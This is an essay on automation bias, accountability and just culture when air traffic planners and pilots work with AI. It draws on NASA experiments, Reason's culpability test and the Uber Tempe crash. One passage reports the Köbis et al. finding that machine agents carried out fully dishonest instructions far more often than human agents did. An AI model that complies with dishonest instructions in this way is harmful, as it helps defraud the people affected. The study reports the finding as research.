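The pilots' associations ECA and IFALPA care less about names than about what the software may do. They want AI to offer pilots options, never a single fixed outcome, and to show how it selected them and how confident it is in each. The pilot would choose an option and start any action. The associations also object to campaigns that promote trust in AI as if it were a brand. They think trust should come from certification, understanding and training, and that professionals should challenge AI outputs and test them under pressure. Training is therefore part of the argument for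 keeping authority with pilots, because a pilot who has never practised rejecting an option has little real choice.

The FAA's argument about prediction seems sound. A human controller who has resolved 99 conflicts well will usually notice that the hundredth is strange and ask for help, whereas software may handle it like the others and get it wrong without warning. But the agency cites no experiment showing that people who call software a teammate rely on it more. Experiments for NASA in the 1990s showed that people also rely too much on machines that nobody could mistake for a colleague.

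### Teaching people about automation bias

*Automation*, Skitka's final report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students each flew eight simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map, and pressed buttons when certain events occurred. Half the students also had an automated aid, a panel of text that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce 6 of the 100 events, and on 6 other occasions it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted.

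Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Psychologists call it an omission error when someone fails to respond because the automation has not raised an alert. Students with the aid also made what psychologists call commission errors, following an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. The aid was still worth having, because students who used it responded correctly to about 89 events in 100, compared with 84 for those who did not.

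Skitka had told the students that the aid could fail and that the gauges and map were always accurate. Afterwards they estimated that the aid had announced about 81% of events, when it had announced 94%. They relied on it too much even though they thought it less reliable than it was. A course that teaches only that AI makes mistakes may therefore tell people what they already believe, without changing how often they check the AI's output.

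A second experiment tested three kinds of training on 144 students, who worked alone or in pairs. The researchers taught one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and another that they must. They instructed the third group to check as well, but also explained that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, described omission and commission errors, and showed how to prevent each. Half of the students also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

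| Training | Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 |
|---|---|
| Students may check | 3.84 |
| Students must check | 3.31 |
| Explanation of automation bias, and students must check | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias cut commission errors by about a third compared with the ordinary training. Ordering people to check made no reliable difference, and neither did the word "Verify". This result is useful to course writers because a rule that staff must always check the AI is easy to issue and looks good in an audit.

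None of the training reduced omission errors. Students missed an average of 1.85 of the six events that the aid failed to announce, probably because a silent failure, unlike a wrong instruction, gives people nothing to check. To catch these events, they would have to watch the gauges the whole time, and much of the benefit of having an aid is that they no longer need to.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick also found that pairs of students were as likely as individuals to miss unannounced events and to follow wrong instructions. The second student in each pair also had to solve arithmetic problems, much as a real copilot has other work. An organisation therefore cannot assume that putting a second person at the same screen adds a check against automation bias.

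The result on omission errors matters most for the control centre, because when the Digital Executive misses a conflict, it gives no instruction for anyone to question. In the earlier invented example, a planner who relied on the software missed 60% of the conflicts it had missed, while a planner who checked independently missed 5%. Nothing in these experiments suggests that a training course would bring the first figure down to the second.

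The experiments are limited because the participants were students, they were tested minutes after their training, and checking took only a glance at the same screen. Professionals have more practice and more at stake, but they work long shifts, during which they may forget an explanation from a course they took months earlier. Even the best-trained students followed 43% of the wrong instructions.

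*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) discusses evidence that wrong AI advice made radiologists less accurate at every level of experience. A centre therefore cannot rely on the experience of its senior staff to prevent automation bias. This does not contradict Skitka's result, because experience is not the same as training about the bias.

Warnings work better when they are specific to the system. In *Check the box!*, Kupfer et al. (2023) asked people to choose job applicants with the help of an AI system. Some participants received general information, some learned about possible errors in the system, and some read that the decision was their responsibility. Those who learned about system errors checked the applicants' details more thoroughly, and more thorough checking was associated with better choices. Unexpectedly for the researchers, the reminder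 about responsibility did not have this effect.

### Does it help to tell people they are accountable?

That result casts doubt on the advice to reinforce accountability. If reminding people that they are responsible does not make them check, telling staff that they remain accountable may do little for safety, even if it is true. Other experiments had more encouraging results, and the differences between the experiments help to explain when accountability works.

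*Accountability and automation bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) reports the best-known favourable result. The study used the same kind of simulated flight and varied what the students were accountable for. Students accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions made fewer omission and commission errors than students who were not accountable. Accountability for other parts of the task did not bring the same benefit. The two effective kinds of accountability reduced even the errors on silent failures, which training about the bias had not done. A control centre that holds planners accountable mainly for delays should therefore not expect them to spend more time checking.

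In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance in a Visual Search Task?* (Shah and Bliss, 2017), 52 students used an automated aid to identify friends and enemies in a simulated battle. Students whose aid was right 60% of the time made more errors than those whose aid was right 80% of the time, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance.

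In León, Chiou and Wilkins's *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, 40 people managed resources with an AI agent, and half expected to have to justify their strategy. That half shared more. This change in cooperation does not show that they were better at catching the agent's mistakes.

Having to give reasons does not always improve judgement. Hoffmann, Gaissmaier and Helversen (2017) asked participants to justify their judgements on randomly chosen trials. In two experiments, this made participants less confident but no more accurate, and it did not change how they reached their judgements. Their task did not involve an unreliable machine, which may explain the difference. Extra effort helps someone who could find the error by looking at a gauge, but it helps much less if the person is already doing their best with the information available.

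The evidence on professionals is less favourable than the evidence on students. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation failed or gave misleading information. Making some pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to double-check it and less likely to make errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World* (Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) describes the same pattern in parallel research on students and commercial pilots.

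The study cannot show that organisations should instil a feeling of accountability instead of imposing it, because the researchers did not choose which pilots felt accountable. They looked for a connection between feeling accountable and checking instruments only after the experiment, and careful pilots may be more likely to do both. Imposing accountability may also have had no effect because the pilots already had plenty. Their licences and lives depend on their flying, so knowing that a researcher would question them afterwards may not have made them work any harder.

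When Mosier and colleagues asked the pilots to describe their decisions, some also remembered seeing cues that had not been there. A pilot may sincerely report having checked a warning light that never came on. Asking staff whether they check the AI is therefore a poor way for a manager to find out, and a record of which screens they opened would be more reliable.

Wilkins, in a thesis on accountability and automation, notes that most accountability research concerns relations between people, and that it is unclear how far the results apply to today's technology. With that caution, the experiments suggest that telling people they are responsible differs from giving them an occasion to explain themselves. Participants in the hiring experiment read a statement about responsibility that did not require them to show how they had chosen. The favourable experiments made accountability part of the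 task. A centre could do the same by reviewing a few of each planner's decisions every month, including some that turned out well, and asking what the planner had checked. Nobody seems to have tested this arrangement with professionals and modern AI, so a centre that tries it should measure whether checking improves.

### Does sharing a decision with a machine weaken responsibility?

The opposite worry is that "shared responsibility" makes people feel less responsible. In *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, Cummings warns that computer systems that weaken their users' sense of moral agency could erode accountability.

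Skitka's first experiment offers some support. After the flights, students who had used the aid rated whether it had allowed them to "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly tended to have made more errors, with a correlation of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). A careless reading of "shared responsibility" would encourage a similar attitude. But the students answered after the task, so those who had followed the aid may have been describing what they had done. The exact figures are also uncertain because the analysis included only 39 students.

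*Sharing responsibility with a machine* (2019), by Oliver Kirchkamp and Christina Strobel, tested this more directly using the dictator game, an economics experiment in which one person decides how to divide money with another, who has no say. In their version, the decision was made jointly by either two people or a person and a machine. People who decided with a machine felt no less responsible or guilty than those who decided with another person. The choices people made in the two cases differed only slightly, and the difference was not statistically significant.

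A study in *Nature* by Nils Köbis and colleagues, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), seems to contradict this. Participants earned more by reporting higher rolls of a die. About 95% were honest when they reported the rolls themselves, compared with about three-quarters when they wrote explicit rules for a machine to report on their behalf. Fewer than one in five were honest when they could only give the machine a general goal, somewhere between accuracy and profit.

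Kirchkamp and Strobel compared a machine partner with a human partner, and in both cases the person had to make an explicit choice about the money. Köbis and colleagues compared acting oneself with instructing a machine, and varied how explicitly people had to state what they wanted. Someone who chooses "profit" on a dial can benefit from a lie without telling one or asking for one. Dishonesty rose most where the instruction was vaguest.

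When Köbis and colleagues let people write instructions in ordinary language, requests to cheat were not consistently more common with a machine agent than with a human one. This fits Kirchkamp and Strobel's result quite well. However, the machine agents carried out fully dishonest instructions far more often than the human agents did. Delegating to people therefore provides an easily overlooked safeguard, because some of them refuse to cheat.

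Neither study involved safety, and the sums of money were small, but the results suggest that managers need a different lesson about AI from the planner's. A manager who tells software to "minimise delay" can get smaller gaps between aircraft without ordering them. A manager who has to write down the minimum distance, and how many extra missed conflicts the change will allow, would find it hard to make that choice without noticing. Controllers might also object to an unsafe order, whereas the Digital Executive would carry it out. The centre should therefore teach managers to give AI systems explicit limits, and should record who set each one.

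### Where training runs out

The evidence supports telling people how a particular system fails, explaining the errors that people make with automation, and giving staff regular occasions to account for how they checked it. It gives much less support to general reminders that AI can be wrong, that staff must verify everything or that they are responsible. A notice for planners at the centre, using the invented miss rate from earlier, might read:

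> The software separates aircraft in this sector. It misses about 1 conflict in 100, most often when an aircraft changes its route in an emergency. It gives no warning when it misses one. The head of operations is accountable for its use, and you are accountable for the aircraft you accept into the sector. Report anything it does that you cannot explain.

The notice does not use "shared responsibility". If the centre wants to keep the phrase, it should add that people and software share the work, and that the centre, its staff and the developer answer for the result. Nobody has tested this wording, so the centre should find out what planners think it means before putting it on a wall.

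Even a perfect notice would not give the planner more time. In the earlier example, the planner had 60 seconds after an alert to separate two aircraft but needed 70. If training cut the time taken to find the aircraft and choose a turn from 30 seconds to 15, the planner would need 55 seconds. That would leave five seconds to spare, which would be lost if a pilot asked for the instruction to be repeated. An earlier alert would help more and would not require any training.

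Checking also takes time in ordinary operations. If the software makes 60 decisions an hour and a proper check of each takes 90 seconds, the planner would need an hour and a half to check an hour's work. The Tech Policy Press commentary *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* argues that short deadlines and productivity targets lead people to accept the machine's output routinely instead of scrutinising it, and that relying on the machine becomes a rational response. A manager who sends such a planner on another course about automation bias is treating the result of a staffing decision as the planner's personal failing. The centre could have the planner check fewer decisions, for example only the unusual ones, but this works only if the method used to select them does not share the software's blind spots.

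CSET's *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from a Georgetown University research centre, finds that interfaces can also contribute to automation bias, even among highly trained pilots. It treats users, technical design and organisations as separate sources of the problem. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* explains that showing ratings on several factors instead of one overall score helped in the hiring experiment. With several ratings, people can do more than accept or reject a score. They can notice, for example, that a candidate with a high total has none of the experience the job requires.

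BrainFacts also describes a study of 40 clinicians who examined scans of injured knees. With AI, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%, but almost half of the remaining mistakes came from automation bias. The researchers then studied the AI's errors and adjusted the model to make it less likely to mislead clinicians. Because this approach changes the AI itself, its benefit does not depend on clinicians remembering their training when they are tired.

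The control centre probably needs a separate conflict alert for silent failures, using different data and methods from the Digital Executive's. Training did reduce errors that planners could see and check, and the alert would turn some omissions into errors of that kind. The centre could then test the whole arrangement in a simulator by planting conflicts that the software misses, soon after the course and again six months later. If planners still miss more of these conflicts than the accountable executive has agreed to tolerate, the centre should change the design or the staffing before it orders more training.

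## Judging individuals after an error made with AI

Some planners will make mistakes even with better training and an extra alert, and the centre will learn about many of these mistakes only if the planners report them. Suppose a planner approves a bad turn the software suggested, then notices and reverses it before the aircraft come close. Nobody else may know it happened. The centre needs the report because the software could give the same advice in another sector, but the planner may fear being fired for the mistake.

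The planner has to decide whether to report an error before finding out what managers consider fair, so an assurance that they will be fair isn't enough. ICAO therefore requires an organisation to state in its safety policy which types of behaviour are unacceptable and when disciplinary action will not apply. A just culture depends on distinguishing conduct that deserves blame from errors that go unpunished so that people will report them.

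### What the rules protect

Reason describes two reporting schemes that set out their terms in advance. If American pilots reported their own violations to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System within ten days, the FAA would not fine them or suspend their certificates, provided that the violation was inadvertent, involved no crime, accident or lack of competence, and was their first in five years. NASA received about 400 reports a month at first and more than 2,000 by the mid-1990s. British Airways reserved discipline for rare cases in which an employee took risks that no reasonably prudent colleague would have taken. Its crews filed more than three times as many reports in 1995 as in 1990.

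More reports do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. Reason also cites a Swedish study, mainly of individual workplace accidents, in which a reporting scheme led staff to make more suggestions but did not significantly reduce the accident rate.

In Europe, just culture has a legal definition, which *Just Culture and Artificial Intelligence* (Baumgartner and Malakis, 2023) quotes in full. Under it, front-line operators and others are not punished for actions, omissions or decisions that are "commensurate with their experience and training", but gross negligence, wilful violations and destructive acts are not tolerated. Baumgartner and Malakis, both air traffic controllers, stress that these last three terms come from regulators and not from the study of human performance.

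The preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* (2014) says that organisations and authorities should use reports only to maintain or improve safety, not to attribute blame or liability. It also suggests clearly separating the department that handles reports from the rest of the organisation. Article 16(10), reproduced on the web page *European Union Regulations*, makes exceptions to the protection for wilful misconduct, and for a "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility.

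ICAO's rules on safety data are similar. States must stop anyone from using the data in disciplinary, civil, administrative or criminal proceedings against staff or organisations, unless an exception applies. This is compulsory for voluntary reports but only a recommendation for reports that the law requires people to make. There are three exceptions:

- The facts reasonably indicate that gross negligence, wilful misconduct or criminal activity may have caused the event.
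- The administration of justice requires the data, and the benefits of releasing it outweigh the likely damage to future reporting.
- Safety requires the data, and the benefits outweigh the same damage.

The first exception does not involve weighing the damage to future reporting, and national law determines what counts as gross negligence. A planner therefore cannot be sure how a court will classify a decision to trust or reject software that is new to everyone.

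EUROCONTROL, a European air traffic management organisation, has tried to reduce this uncertainty with a model prosecution policy, described in *Just Culture* (Licu, Cioponea and Shorrock, 2023). The policy would limit criminal charges to gross negligence and wilful misconduct. Where national law allows, prosecutors would not charge people who acted as a reasonable person would have in the same circumstances. But the policy is only a model, and prosecutors remain independent.

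### The culpability test

Reason offers a decision tree for judging whether a person is to blame for an unsafe act. Investigators apply it separately to each unsafe act that contributed to an accident or a near miss. The result depends mainly on what the person intended.

| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the action and its consequences? | Sabotage or other deliberate harm | Next question |
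| Had the person taken an unauthorised substance? | Substance abuse, with mitigation if it was for a medical condition | Next question |
| Was the person knowingly breaking safe operating procedures? | Possible reckless violation if the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct; otherwise a system-induced violation | Next question |
| Does the act pass the substitution test? | Blameless error, with training or counselling if the person has a history of unsafe acts | Next question |
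| Were there deficiencies in training or selection, or was the person inexperienced? | System-induced error | Possible negligent error |

Deliberate harm and substance abuse without medical grounds are clearly unacceptable, and Reason thinks they may be matters for the courts. He assigns no blame for errors in the "system-induced" and "blameless" categories unless there are aggravating factors. The categories in between, including both kinds of violation and possible negligence, need careful judgement.

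The medical question comes from a 1975 case in which the co-pilot of a Boeing 747 descending towards Nairobi misheard an instruction and set the autopilot to level out about 300 feet below the height of the airfield. The captain saved the aircraft. The co-pilot had been treating a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness and nausea, which Reason considers wrong but less blameworthy than taking drugs for pleasure.

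Neil Johnston's substitution test is the most important question for honest mistakes. Investigators ask whether someone with similar qualifications and experience, in the same position, would probably have behaved differently, given how events looked at the time. If not, blame is inappropriate. The final question protects some people who fail this test. For example, faulty wiring contributed to the Clapham Junction rail disaster, and a properly trained technician would have done the work differently. But the technician who did the wiring was hardworking, largely self-taught and poorly supervised, so Reason counts the mistake as system-induced.

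Reason gives more than one version of the substitution test. Johnston's version concerns what a comparable person would probably have done. Reason also suggests asking colleagues whether they could be sure of not making a similar error, and when he explains the tree he asks whether a competent, well-motivated person *could* have made the error. If 2 in 10 comparable planners would have made the same mistake, the planner fails Johnston's version, because most colleagues would have done better, but passes the other two. An organisation should choose one version before an error occurs, since otherwise managers can pick the one that gives the verdict they want.

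### Three planners

In the original air traffic scenario, the Human Planner has no power over the Digital Executive's decisions, so there is nothing to judge the planner on. Suppose instead that the software proposes each turn and the planner approves or rejects it.

The software proposes a left turn that takes one aircraft towards another. The planner approves it, and the two aircraft lose separation. The planner meant to approve the turn but not to cause a conflict, had taken no drugs and had broken no procedure, so the verdict depends on the substitution test. If the software is usually right, most colleagues would probably have approved the turn too, which makes the error blameless.

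But colleagues may clear the planner only because they all have the same automation bias. Clearing the planner is still fair, since it would be arbitrary to punish one person for what nearly everyone does. The centre has a problem, though, because another planner is likely to make the same error.

The verdict also depends on what the screen showed. Few planners would have approved the new route if the display showed it crossing another aircraft's path in red, but most might have if it showed only "turn left 20 degrees" and a button. The centre could replay the recorded display to ten other planners who do not know the outcome, and count how many approve the turn. This would be better evidence than asking colleagues who know the outcome to imagine the situation. But the planners might suspect a trap and look harder than usual, so the count would probably understate how common the error is.

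On another day the software correctly proposes a right turn. The planner finds this odd, orders a left turn instead, and two aircraft lose separation. If the centre's rules require planners to follow the advice, the left turn is a knowing violation, and investigators have to ask whether the rule was workable and correct. If the rules leave the decision to the planner, it is an ordinary error of judgement. Many colleagues might have made the same error if the software showed no reason for its advice and had been wrong in similar traffic the week before. A planner who ignored a clear explanation on the screen would be harder to excuse.

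A centre that punishes overrides that turn out to be wrong will also lose some correct ones. In the earlier example of an advisory system, disciplining controllers for rejecting 12 good recommendations in January would discourage them from questioning advice, which is how they caught 18 wrong recommendations.

The third planner is working through a busy hour like the one described earlier. The procedure requires the planner to check all 60 of the software's proposals, which would take an hour and a half to do properly. The planner starts approving proposals unchecked, and one of them is wrong. The planner knowingly broke the procedure, but because the procedure was unworkable, this is a system-induced violation. Reason says that the problem then lies more with the system than with the individual, although he still places such violations in his grey area.

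On a quiet night with ten proposals, the checks would take only 15 minutes, and a planner who skipped them to watch a film might be reckless. With 30 proposals, the checks would take 45 minutes and leave 15 for coordinating traffic, and reasonable people could disagree about whether that was workable. The centre should decide beforehand which checks planners may drop when they run out of time. Some planners never decide to stop checking, but do a little less each week until they approve proposals automatically. It is then unclear whether they knowingly broke a procedure.

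These cases suggest some additions to the test:

| New question | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| What did the AI display, and what did it leave out? | The substitution test is fair only if the imagined colleague has the same information |
| Did the person have the authority, information and time to override it? | Without them, the person had no real choice |
| What had the organisation told staff about following or rejecting advice? | The answer decides whether an override broke a procedure |
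| Had the software changed since the person last trained on it? | Experience of the old version may have misled them |

### The double bind

Investigators who judge by the outcome can fault one of the first two planners for not noticing that the advice was wrong and the other for not trusting it. Kirwan (2024), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*, calls this a double bind, because a pilot or controller may be blamed both for following an AI system's bad advice and for rejecting its good advice. In Kirwan's view, certification could make this worse, because once a regulator has approved the software as fit for purpose, suspicion will tend to fall on the person using it.

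Kirwan expects some staff to avoid using the AI and others to agree with it whenever a case is unclear. Their reports may also become less honest. A controller who writes "I did consider that the AI's advice might be incorrect" gives investigators useful information, but a prosecutor could use the same sentence as evidence that the controller saw the danger and went ahead.

Kirwan and two other specialists in safety culture went through 48 items from a staff questionnaire and predicted how an advanced AI assistant might change the answers. They could not survey users because aviation had no such assistants yet.

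The harm depends partly on whether the two mistakes carry equal penalties. Let *p* be the probability that the advice is wrong, as the planner sees it. *F* is the penalty for following wrong advice, and *O* is the penalty for overriding correct advice. A planner who cares only about avoiding punishment will override when

*p* × *F* > (1 − *p*) × *O*, which is the same as *p* > *O* / (*F* + *O*).

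If the penalties are equal, the planner overrides when the advice is more likely wrong than right, which is sensible if both mistakes would do equal harm. If the penalty for overriding correct advice is four times the penalty for following wrong advice, the planner overrides only when more than 80% sure that the advice is wrong, so a planner who is 75% sure will follow it. Real planners also care about the aircraft, so the effect would be weaker in practice. Equal penalties remove the distortion, but they still give planners a reason to hide what they did. The centre can avoid both problems by punishing planners for neither choice if they acted honestly and with reasonable care.

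### Proposals for adapting just culture

Kirwan proposes that organisations' policies define "genuine error" to include a reasonable decision to follow or reject AI advice, whatever the outcome. Senior managers would agree the policy with the unions, and investigators would develop methods for events that involve both people and AI. Because an internal policy does not bind a court, Kirwan also suggests "legal sandboxes", in which lawyers argue invented cases to test whether such defences would succeed.

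Kirwan also recommends limits on the AI's own records. Like a flight recorder, an assistant that logs every exchange could show investigators what a crew knew and when. But if managers can read the logs, staff may regard the assistant as an informer and watch what they say around it. Where national law requires background conversation to be recorded in cockpits and control rooms, ICAO already requires states to protect the recordings. Whether this protection covers an AI assistant's log may depend on how a state defines such recordings and on who keeps the log. The centre should therefore settle this with the developer before it installs the system.

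Baumgartner and Malakis go further and think just culture itself may need redefining. They point out that the EU definition measures conduct against a person's training, but controllers receive no formal training in machine learning. It will therefore be hard to blame them for decisions involving AI, and Baumgartner and Malakis conclude that responsibility moves towards the organisation, which has to provide the training.

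Their argument is sound, but a manager could use it against the planners. After giving them a two-day course, the centre might claim that they knew the risks and have no excuse. That would be unfair if the course did not enable people to catch the error. In the NASA-funded experiments on automation bias, training did not reduce the errors students made when the automation failed to alert them to an event. The centre should have to show that people with the same training usually catch such an error, not just that the planners attended the course.

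The definition can probably stay as it is. Kirwan observes that its language of negligence and wilful acts fits people and not software, but its purpose is to decide whom to punish, and nobody needs to decide whether to punish the Digital Executive. The difficulty is in applying the definition to people whose information came from a machine, which the added questions address.

Courts may be slower to adapt than airlines and control centres. EUROCONTROL runs a course that trains pilots and controllers to advise prosecutors. Licu and colleagues report that by 2023 the course had drawn pilots and controllers from 36 countries and legal professionals from 23. EUROCONTROL also held a conference on justice and automation in September 2025. Its *Human Factors Newsletter* (2025) reports that law and regulation were struggling to keep pace, that courts had little freedom in applying existing law,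 and that senior leaders and policymakers were often missing from the discussion. Their absence matters because they approve the systems and the staffing.

### Who draws the line?

The safety researcher Sidney Dekker is known for a more basic criticism of just culture. On this view, "negligent" is a judgement that somebody makes about an act, usually somebody with more power than the person who committed it, rather than a fact that investigators can discover. Who draws the line between acceptable and negligent acts therefore matters more than where they draw it.

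The criticism is particularly strong when AI is involved. At the control centre, the head of operations might decide whether the planner was careless while also being accountable for the software that misled the planner, and so would benefit from a finding of carelessness. The developer may hold the only record of what the software displayed, and it also has an interest in which explanation is accepted.

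Reason partly anticipates this by suggesting a jury of the person's peers. He also describes the engineer David Marx's method for reviewing disciplinary cases, which several US airlines used for maintenance staff with the support of the machinists' union. The Aerospace Corporation's *Just Culture and the Psychology of Failure* (2026) likewise holds that only people with first-hand knowledge of a system's messiness can properly assess what went wrong. But planners who know the work may still be unable to interpret the software's logs. A fairer panel would include planners from another centre and an engineer who works for neither the centre nor the developer, and exclude everyone who approved the system.

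Dekker is also associated with restorative justice, which changes the purpose of the inquiry. ICAO's *Retributive vs Restorative Just Culture* contrasts a retributive approach, which looks back at the harm and assigns consequences, with a restorative one, which looks ahead to repairing trust. Restorative inquiries begin by establishing who was hurt, what they need and who should provide it, and treat no single account as the whole truth. The planner who approved the bad turn would explain how the turn looked at the time and help redesign the display, while the centre would support the planner and explain what it would change.

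For most errors, this seems better than a hearing about fault because it produces more information and harms the people involved less. The centre still needs a line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. If a planner sabotages the software or comes to work drunk every week, colleagues and passengers need protection whether or not anyone repairs the relationship. Prosecutors will also draw their own line, whatever the centre does.

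### Does anyone still answer for the error?

The opposite worry is that being understanding about these errors lets everyone escape responsibility. A planner could approve every proposal without looking at it and blame the software, and the managers could then blame "the system" for the planner's behaviour.

Reason shares the first half of this worry. He thinks a blanket amnesty would lack credibility because people at the front line usually know which colleagues habitually break the rules, and he notes that these colleagues endanger their workmates first. He justifies punishment more by fairness and protection than by improving the offender, since he reports that delayed punishment generally breeds resentment without improving behaviour. A suspension months after an incident, at the end of a long inquiry, is a delayed punishment. The centre may have good reason to remove a reckless planner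 from duty, but it should not expect disciplining someone for an honest mistake to make the other planners more careful.

The worry about managers is more serious. The test ends for the individual once the error is judged "system-induced", and an organisation that stops there has excused the planner without asking who induced the error. ICAO's rules could even make it easier for the organisation not to ask, since they protect organisations as well as staff from the use of safety data in legal proceedings.

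However, the test is not restricted to front-line staff. Reason meant investigators to apply it to acts by different people at various points in the sequence, and the EU definition covers "other persons" as well as front-line operators. It can therefore be applied to the manager who required 90 minutes of checks in every hour. If nobody had measured how long a check takes, many competent managers might have made the same mistake. If planners had reported the problem three times and the manager had left the procedure unchanged, most comparable managers would have acted differently, and the manager may well have been negligent.

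A blameless manager is still accountable, since accountability does not depend on fault. *How Safety Culture has to Change with AI* (SCSC Newsletter, 2025) reports that the safety specialist Adam Johns warned a London seminar against treating accountability as a synonym for blame. ICAO also expressly allows states to use protected data for preventive, corrective or remedial action that safety requires, so protecting the planner's report does not prevent a regulator from ordering the centre to change its staffing.

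The planner who approves everything unread is harder to deal with. The software's logs would show the pattern, for example 200 approvals in a row at two seconds each. But if managers search the logs for people to discipline, planners will learn to wait ten seconds before clicking, and the logs will no longer show who is checking. The centre could instead let its safety department use the logs to find overloaded sectors and poor displays, and release an individual's record only when an independent panel sees signs of recklessness. It would catch fewer careless planners but learn much more about why the others had stopped checking.

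## How blame falls on the person nearest the machine

The control centre's fair disciplinary test binds only the centre. After a real collision, journalists and police would start forming a view within hours, long before anyone studied the software's logs. Prosecutors and jurors might follow. Several well-documented cases suggest that outsiders tend to look first at whoever was at the controls.

### The moral crumple zone

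When an automated system fails, the blame can fall on a human operator who had limited control over it. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, calls such an operator a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation by making the person seem to be at fault. Elish thinks this can happen by accident as well as by intention.

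She uses the idea to explain who gets blamed once responsibility is unclear, and relies on Nissenbaum's four barriers to explain why it becomes unclear.

Elish's cases suggest a sequence of steps, though she doesn't set one out herself. The operator is formally in charge but has little influence over what the system does. After the accident, the operator's actions are easy to see and describe, while the decisions that shaped the system are old and scattered. The organisations that made those decisions then have reason to leave attention on the operator. Her two main cases are the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979 and the loss of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic in 2009, which killed all 228 people on board.

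| | Three Mile Island | Air France 447 |
|---|---|---|
| Formal control | Operators could override the automatic safety system, and did | The pilots had to fly by hand after ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected |
| Limits on real control | No instrument directly showed the level of cooling water | Two pilots had little experience of flying without heavy automation, and the stall warning sounded again when they began to correct the stall |
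| What the news emphasised | "Human error" | The pilots' failure to understand the situation |
| What received less attention | Managers had saved money on valve tests and left a recurring blockage unrepaired | Airbus knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but not yet on this aircraft |

The last step has the least support, because Elish says little about motives. Three Mile Island provides at least a hint of it, since early coverage relied on press releases from the plant's management, the state governor's office and the nuclear regulator, and two of the three had their own decisions to defend.

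In her account of autopilots, the pilot can be blamed without anyone having a bad motive. Under the US certification rules she describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. Nobody certifies how well the pilot and the software work together. If the handover goes wrong, investigators can find that the autopilot met its requirements, which leaves only the pilot to blame.

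Sometimes people blame the machine rather than its operator. In the 1980s a computerised radiation machine, the Therac-25, gave several patients massive overdoses, and newspapers blamed the computer. Elish points out that the public learned of the accidents almost two years after the first overdose, when investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technicians also could not tell that the machine had malfunctioned. Her comparison suggests that operators are most likely to be blamed when the news breaks quickly and they had some chance, however small, of preventing the harm.

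Elish chose these cases to illustrate an idea, so they can't show how common moral crumple zones are. The term also doesn't settle what an operator deserves, because someone can be blamed too much and still deserve some blame. The Air France pilots, by her own account, had enough time and knowledge to recover from the stall, at least in principle.

The habit of blaming operators is older than AI. Kroll and colleagues recall that American carmakers used to blame crashes on reckless drivers, until Ralph Nader's 1965 book *Unsafe at Any Speed* presented car safety as a responsibility shared by many parties. They see a similar tendency in AI safety methods that rely on users to notice what the developer missed.

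### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car operated by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. It was the first time an autonomous vehicle had killed a pedestrian. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel and was responsible for watching the road and taking over in an emergency. The fullest account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

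The car's sensors detected Herzberg in plenty of time. The software then failed to work out what she was or where she was going.

| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | It reclassified her as an unknown object and assumed that she was not moving |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It classified her as a vehicle, then switched several times between vehicle and unknown object |
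| 2.6 | It classified her as a bicycle, and soon predicted that she would travel along the next lane |
| 1.5 | It classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency, and held off braking |
| 0.2 | It sounded an alert and began a plan to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | Vasquez began to steer |

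Two design decisions explain most of this failure. The software discarded an object's past positions whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept losing the evidence that Herzberg was walking steadily across the road. Uber's engineers also had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

Third, Uber made the software wait one second after recognising an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The delay allowed time for the software to check the hazard or for the driver to take over. But the software did not alert the driver at the start of that second, during which the car travelled about 60 feet. If the strongest braking Uber allowed could no longer prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gently, instead of using that braking to make the collision less severe. Vasquez got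 her warning a fifth of a second before the impact, which came at 39 miles an hour.

The car was a Volvo with its own automatic braking system, but Uber's software switched that system off. The two sets of radar could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in the pedestrian's movement. Its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three.

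### What the driver did, and what Uber had left to her

Vasquez was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. She looked down again about six seconds before the crash and looked up with about one second left. She told investigators she had been attending to the car's control tablet, but the tablet's data showed she had not been using it.

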